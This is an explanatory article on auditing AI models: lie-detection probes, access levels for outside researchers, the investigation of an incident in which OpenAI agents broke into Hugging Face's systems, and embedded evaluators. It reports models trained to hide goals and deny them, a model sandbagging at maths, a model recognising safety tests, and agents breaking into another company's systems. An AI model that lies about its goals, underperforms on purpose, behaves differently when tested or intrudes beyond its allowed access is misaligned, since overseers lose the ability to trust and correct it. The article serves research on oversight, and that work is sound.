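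With only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries the probe could use. Seeing the classifier's raw score raised it by 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05, probably because the first layer keeps information about the input that later layers discard. Access was clearly the most useful resource here, but these gains bring the AUROC to only about 0.69 with every layer visible, and the classifiers were far smaller than any language model.

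#### Lies

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, using replies from a public collection called Liars' Bench. A model had to say whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. These are average AUROCs:

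| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A hundred transcripts with one hidden layer were slightly better than 3,000 without any. On average, that layer added 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. Mistral, one of the four models, was an exception. Its deeper layers kept helping, and more data could make up for missing hidden layers.

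The advantage of hidden layers may be smaller against a better black-box detector. The black-box probes received each question and reply only as compressed word counts, so they could hardly check whether the reply was true. A capable language model that reads the same text might have learned the correct answer in training. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are lower bounds on what an auditor could do with each set of resources.

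The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance in one new setting, where a model changes its usual answer because the user has expressed a harmful intention. When probes had access to hidden layers, more training data usually made them slightly worse on new lies. The probes may have learned to detect traces of the instruction to deceive, which wouldn't help when a model lies for another reason. Auditors rarely know what kind of lie to expect, so this poor generalisation matters more to them than the choice between one hidden layer and six.

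### Lies that models learn in training

Auditors worry more about lies a model learned in training than about lies its prompt tells it to tell. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four detectors on both kinds. Two were probes on activations, one used the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions, and one was a language model that read the audited model's written reasoning.

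In tests on 31 open-weight models with up to a trillion weights, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. The researchers then trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. For example, one set of these models assumed the user was female and chose French word endings accordingly, but claimed to have no information about the user's gender.

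On these trained liars, the median balanced accuracy of the activation and probability detectors fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 to between 0.50 and 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it accepts, so chance is 0.50. The detector that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers, when building the test, had used the written reasoning to confirm what each model believed.

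Lie detectors are hard to test on models trained to say false things, because the models may not be lying. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. Training might instead have changed its belief or taught it the answer as a reflex. To show that it is lying, researchers need evidence of its belief, which already requires a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven earlier families of models with trained behaviours and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. A detector that fails on such a model may therefore not be flawed.

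Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, obtained much better results with probes trained on about 153,000 varied transcripts. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven from Cooney's team and one of their own. When judging whether a denial was false, their best type of probe had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately does badly at maths. AUROC and balanced accuracy are different measures, so these figures don't show exactly how much the newer probes improved. The researchers also kept only lies that were recognisable from the written reasoning, which may again have favoured models with clear beliefs.

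They also tried a simple method that needs no activations. After the denial, they asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and computed

score = log P(No) − log P(Yes).

As a made-up example, suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 0.1 after an honest denial and 0.3 after a lie. It would most likely answer "Yes" both times, but the score rises from −2.2 to −0.8. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. An auditor with grey-box access to output probabilities could therefore have done about as well on this test as one with full white-box access. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe earlier comparisons of white-box and black-box detectors as mixed, and their own results on hidden goals don't change that.

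With their own model, an audit's result can depend heavily on the situation in which the auditor questions the model. When its instructions say that the user is a business customer, the model steers questions about processors towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of these false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When the instructions said that the user was on the free tier, the model denied the same goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. The researchers suggest that the model "believes" it has the goal only in its business role. An auditor who tested only the free tier would probably have found nothing, even with complete access to the activations.

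Even at the better figure, the detector would raise many false alarms when lies are rare. Among 10,000 denials that include 100 lies, it would catch 94 of the lies and wrongly flag 198 honest denials.

### What a transcript leaves open

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proposes that a monitor that reads a model's internals can outperform one that sees just the transcript, but only on questions the transcript leaves open. This may explain some of the conflicting results. A knowledgeable reader can spot a wrong answer to a factual question from the transcript alone. But if two models deny having a goal in the same words and only one has it, no reader can tell from the transcripts which one is lying.

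Existing tools may not be able to make use of internals even where the principle suggests that internals could help. Denamganaï tested this for natural language autoencoders, in which one network describes an activation in English and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. In all 320 comparisons, the rebuilt activation was closer to the original than one rebuilt from a description of a different conversation. But when the alternative was the same description with one false claim added, the version without the false claim came closer only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points), which is not clearly better than chance. Training never penalises a description for a plausible false detail, so an auditor could read a fluent account of the right topic and still be misled on the point that matters. The test covered 35 descriptions from one released model,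 so other versions could do better.

### Audits by the developer

A developer has every kind of access to its own model, including some that no auditing game has tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised safety tests as tests, so its good behaviour in them might not carry over to ordinary use, a problem that affects all behavioural tests. Before releasing the model in 2025, Anthropic's researchers used their access to find directions in its activations that represented this recognition, then repeated the tests with those directions suppressed.

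Researchers can find such a direction by subtracting the model's activations on one kind of prompt from its activations on a contrasting kind, such as artificial and realistic scenarios. They then subtract a multiple of that direction from the residual stream. Anthropic reported that this made misbehaviour more common in some tests, which suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

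A change like this can have other causes, because a large enough edit to the activations disrupts any model. Developers can partly check for this by comparing the results with those from suppressing random directions of the same size. A related problem misled the agent in the AuditBench study, where models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

An outsider with an API can run the behavioural tests but can't suppress the direction or confirm that the company did. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies should not audit themselves, and propose four levels of assurance for independent audits. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. The best current audits reach only the lowest level, and Brundage and colleagues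 consider the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For the highest level, an auditor with access to activations would also need to know that they came from the right model and the right input.

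## How outside researchers get access to closed models

Researchers outside AI companies have rarely been able to look inside closed models. Bucknall and Trager measured this in 2023, in the same study that sorted kinds of access into five groups. That April they collected 66 papers on AI safety and recorded how the researchers had reached the models they studied. These are their counts for two of the four research areas:

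| Access to the model | Interpretability papers | Evaluation papers |
|---|---|---|
| Internal (the researchers' own organisation built it) | 14 | 5 |
| Open-source model | 9 | 2 |
| API alone | 0 | 5 |
| A mixture | 2 | 3 |

An API was enough for a third of the evaluation papers, which mostly tested behaviour, but for none of the 25 interpretability papers. The count probably overstates how common internal access was, because the search covered publications from five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and papers that cited them. Only one of the 18 papers by academics, across all four areas, relied on an internal model.

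Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said the available access largely determined which projects they took on. One interviewee described trying to study variable binding, where a user tells a model that x and y stand for certain words and then uses x and y in the conversation. GPT-4 did this easily, but outsiders could not examine its internals. Open models such as GPT-Neo 20B struggled with it, and the interviewee doubted it was worth looking for the mechanism behind something a model could not do.

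Another interviewee said that no interpretability technique was mature enough to run on the largest models. Bucknall and Trager concluded that limited access to closed models was not yet holding back interpretability research, since most of it was on toy models.

Cooney and colleagues tested their lie detectors on open models with up to a trillion weights, about 50 times as many as GPT-Neo 20B, so outside researchers should now more often find an open model with the ability they want to study. Interpretability methods also now work on much larger models, as studies of Chinchilla, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed, but employees of the companies that owned these models led all three studies. Because the methods now work on production models, a lack of permission limits outsiders more than it did in 2023.

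### Studying an open model instead

Researchers who study an open-weight model don't need its developer to approve their question or their results. But the best open models are still less capable than the best closed ones, and many interpretability researchers have used models much weaker than both.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 papers from a review of interpretability research and looked up the MMLU score of the largest open model in each. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU. Among papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used no open model that scores above 40%. Much better open models were available by then, and the paper attributes their limited use partly to the difficulty of running them. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of memory, so researchers have to split it across several machines.

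Difficulty is probably only part of the explanation. The addition networks and weight-sparse transformers were small because their builders wanted to explain as much of them as possible. The survey also predates the 2026 audits, several of which used open models with around 70 billion weights.

Open-weight releases often lack training data and checkpoints, and studying an open model can't settle a question about a particular closed one. If a commercial assistant behaves badly, a similar fault in an open model may suggest a cause, but the two models may differ in training and mechanisms.

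### Experiments on a model that stays on a server

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers experiment on large open models without downloading them. It keeps the models loaded on shared processors, and researchers send it experiments written with NNsight, an extension of the common programming library PyTorch.

In an ordinary program, the researcher's code and the model have to run in the same place. NNsight separates them by turning the experiment into an intervention graph, a description of which internal values to read, what to compute from them and which to replace.

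1. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code on her own computer. NNsight records the operations instead of carrying them out.
2. Wherever the code reads an activation, NNsight adds a "getter", a connection that will copy the value out of the model's computation. Wherever the code changes an activation, it adds a "setter", which will put a new value in.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF. The server runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the points she chose.
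4. The server returns only the values she marked to be saved.

In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a researcher sends the prompt "The truth is the" to a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. Her code sets three neurons in layer 16 to the value 10 at the last token and saves the output, and the model continues with "lie". The weights take up about 16 gigabytes, but the researcher sends only a short description of the change and receives only the logits.

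The graph can't contain a loop. A researcher can copy an activation from layer 10 into layer 20, but she can't use an activation from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10. Within that limit, she can do nearly everything she could on her own hardware, including patching, computing gradients, training probes and changing weights.

NDIF also lowers costs by running several researchers' experiments on one copy of the model that is already in memory. On a conventional computing cluster, each researcher reserves processors and loads a separate copy. Petals, an alternative, spreads a model's layers over many volunteers' machines, but it has to send activations back and forth between those machines and the user.

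NDIF solves the hardware problem, but it has permission to host only models whose weights are already public. A company could run similar software on its closed model to give outsiders what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed the intervention graph partly as a technical standard for such services. When Bucknall and Trager asked about this idea in 2023, one interviewee thought researchers could map where information travels in a model without seeing the actual numbers. Another objected that the service would still reveal how many components the model has and how large they are.

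### Why companies refuse, and what might reassure them

The most serious fear is that someone will steal the weights, and an interface that hides the weights but returns every activation may not prevent this. Suppose a matrix W inside a model turns each input x into Wx, and a researcher can save both x and Wx. If the model has width 2 and the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two outputs are the columns of W. Any other two inputs also let her solve for W, as long as neither is a multiple of the other. At width 8,192 she would need 8,192 linearly independent inputs, which a single long document could supply.

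Probabilities reveal less, but they can still reveal a model's width. A model of width *d* computes its logits from only *d* numbers, so however many prompts a researcher sends, at most *d* of the resulting lists of logits can be linearly independent. Counting the independent lists reveals the width. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Carlini and others that recovered details of this kind from closed models.

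Companies also want to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who works with several developers could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Bucknall and Trager point out that even a model's size can be sensitive, since competitors may treat it as a target. Ordinary API access already carries some of these risks, because competitors can train a cheaper model on a better one's answers.

Outside access can also be misused. Evaluators sometimes test versions of a model that refuse nothing, and a malicious evaluator could use one to prepare a cyberattack. Details of how a company's safety filters work would help anyone trying to get around them. Finally, every arrangement with outsiders takes up staff time.

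Researchers have proposed several answers:

- **Tiered access.** Bucknall and Trager suggest giving the most sensitive access only to the most trusted researchers, and no more than each project needs. A board independent of the company's own research could decide on applications.
- **On-site work.** Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of an audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Charnock and colleagues add temporary accounts and logs of everything the visitors open.
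- **Secure interfaces.** An interface can run a probe or an ablation and return only the result. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, has proposed that auditors write their code against a mock system and then have it run on the real one.

Evaluators need protection too, because developers could train their models on the tests. Google DeepMind has tried a system that hides the evaluator's prompts from Google, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

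Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the risks with methods that other industries already use, though they acknowledge that some privacy technology is still too slow or awkward for large models. These measures are better at preventing theft than at settling what auditors can publish. In CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that the information companies guard as intellectual property can also be evidence about a model's risks. No interface can resolve this conflict, because an auditor who has seen the evidence still needs permission to describe it.

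### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had to handle these conflicts under pressure when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited three outsiders to examine what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt from the research organisation Redwood Research.

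Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their access at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They originally had two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and, at OpenAI's request, the role of the test itself. The agreed scope excluded three topics that METR had earlier recommended for such investigations: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

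| | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board | Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, though they could request more data |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, with free API credits, to help analyse the records | Any way to query the main model in the incident |
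| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | A mandate to assess OpenAI's own investigation or its safeguards |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms of their work | The right to publish other non-public information without OpenAI's agreement |

OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't query the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it left the investigators with less access than an ordinary customer has to a commercial model. They could read what the agents had written, but they couldn't probe, ablate or patch the model, or even rerun it with a different prompt to find out what had caused a decision.

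The investigators got better records because they kept asking. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they also had 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board, some of which were in the first set. OpenAI also raised their rate limit for GPT-5.6 Sol from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They needed the higher limit because they were using agents to analyze far more text than three people could read in six days. They warn that these agents made mistakes.

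Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of API credits. They also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

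In an ordinary evaluation that June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API that also showed the model's full written reasoning, and OpenAI supplied a version described as "railfree". This access let METR run its own experiments on the model, but METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could follow a model's training and question the people responsible for it, instead of testing the model shortly before its release.

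Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

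A more independent arrangement followed on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. The METR employees still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

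The last exclusion may matter little for risk assessments based on transcripts, training records and interviews, but it would be a serious problem for interpretability, because a researcher can't patch an attention head without knowing where the heads are.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and was working on a chapter of the next. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic wants evaluators of frontier models to have expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. Its paid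 arrangement with a business partner is hard to reconcile with independence, and the approval requirement in its lowest tier is hard to reconcile with the freedom to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

| Organisation | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
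| Goodfire | Use interpretability to monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour | Model internals |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety documents |

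This arrangement goes further than any of the earlier ones in letting Goodfire's researchers analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which almost no outsider has been able to do with a frontier model. They will publish findings as the work proceeds, but will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work, which seems fair. The arrangement could produce good interpretability research without giving the public an independent check.

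The other agreements let assessors see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. It can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently, although it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"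 doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak with more employees. Those points are reasonable for a pilot, but Altman's September pledge was not for a pilot with selected staff.

By the beginning of December, METR's team at Anthropic had access and OpenAI had signed its agreements, but the pledges had produced few published results. Apollo's assessment is due to last four months and Transluce's six weeks, so neither could have finished in the time since the announcement.

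### What the law requires

These arrangements are mostly voluntary. In late September, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House promising to use independent external auditors, but it is also voluntary.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific, but leaves the depth of access open. Companies that sign it undertake to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code describes appropriate methods as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, without explaining what any of these means for access. Charnock and colleagues propose an interpretation with three levels:

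| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, best practice | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
| 2, state of the art | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant gain in abilities |
| 3, more innovative | White-box | Comprehensive | A very large gain, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

On their reading, which regulators may not adopt, a company could satisfy the code for a minor update without showing anyone any of the model's activations. Outside researchers also need enough time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which would leave little time to study its internals even with full access.

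Of the U.S. measures discussed here, Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest. Signed in July 2026, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, starting on 1 January 2028. Requiring an audit does not in itself determine how deeply the auditor may examine a model. Until now, private contracts have determined this, usually out of public view.

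California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain serious incidents, but Goyal and colleagues explain that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify. The law covers events such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents were being evaluated during the attack. Some pending bills in Congress would require audits of frontier companies.

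All of these measures concern evaluators who check for dangers or compliance. None of them would give an academic the right to examine how a closed model binds variables, so the academic would still have to find an open model that does the same thing.
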